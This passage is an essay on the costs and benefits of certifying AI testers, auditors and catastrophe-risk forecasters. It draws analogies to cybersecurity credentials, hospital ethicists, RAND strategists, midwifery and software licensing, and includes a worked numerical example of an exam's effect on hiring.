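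Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on supply. Suppose 300 people can apply for 250 posts testing AI models, and 180 of them are competent. Employers who choose at random will hire 150 competent people and 100 incompetent ones. Now suppose a compulsory examination passes 80% of the competent applicants and 40% of the rest. That leaves 192 people, of whom 144 are competent. The share of competent staff rises from 60% to 75%, but 58 posts stay empty and employers have 144 competent testers instead of 150. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad tester does compared with no tester. This matters in practice because only a few hundred people specialise in the most advanced systems.

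I think the most serious drawback of certification is false certainty. Hospital employers already risked mistaking the ethicists' certificate for proof of good advice. A minister would very likely trust a "certified AI risk professional's" estimate of the probability of human extinction, even if the examination had covered only terminology and the law.

To deal with obsolescence, the committee suggested testing basic concepts, keeping specialisms narrow and retesting people regularly. This could work for model testers, but it wouldn't stop a subject from becoming rigid when people still disagree about its basic concepts. If an exam had a correct answer to how an AI system might escape human control, sceptics would have to give an answer they thought was wrong or fail.

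Certificates for narrow kinds of testing could therefore meet most of the criteria once the methods settle, much as digital forensics did. A certificate in judging the chance of catastrophe would fail the first condition, and waiting a few years wouldn't help unless somebody found a way to check the answers.

### What it costs to wait

Declining to create an official credential doesn't stop other people from selling one. Sanders said that the bodies already certifying cybersecurity workers should carry on, and employers found the resulting market hard to understand. Some workers valued their certificates, while others left them off their résumés because they thought a certificate would make an employer doubt their technical ability. AI governance is already in a similar position, with private examinations on sale while the British government's consortium is still working out what an auditor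 should know.

People can also be recognised as experts without certificates. Nobody certified the strategists at RAND, but they gained great influence because a defence secretary liked their methods. Without a public standard, recognition depends more on patrons, who don't have to explain their choices. A profession with a register can also remove someone for serious misconduct, whereas an unregistered adviser who hides a conflict of interest may lose one client and find another.

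The harm from delaying certification depends mainly on whether anyone has a tested method to teach. For American midwives, that method was handwashing and a short list of rules, and people died because it was taught late. The ACM's panel looked for a comparable method in software and found none, so licensing in 1999 would have had much less good practice to spread. Some AI safeguards may be closer to handwashing, such as checking that the model on sale is the one an auditor tested. A government could require every auditor to follow such safeguards without first deciding who belongs to the profession. It could also ask anyone who gives it a probability of catastrophe for the kind of record the waste regulators wanted, including the adviser's name, assumptions and interests.
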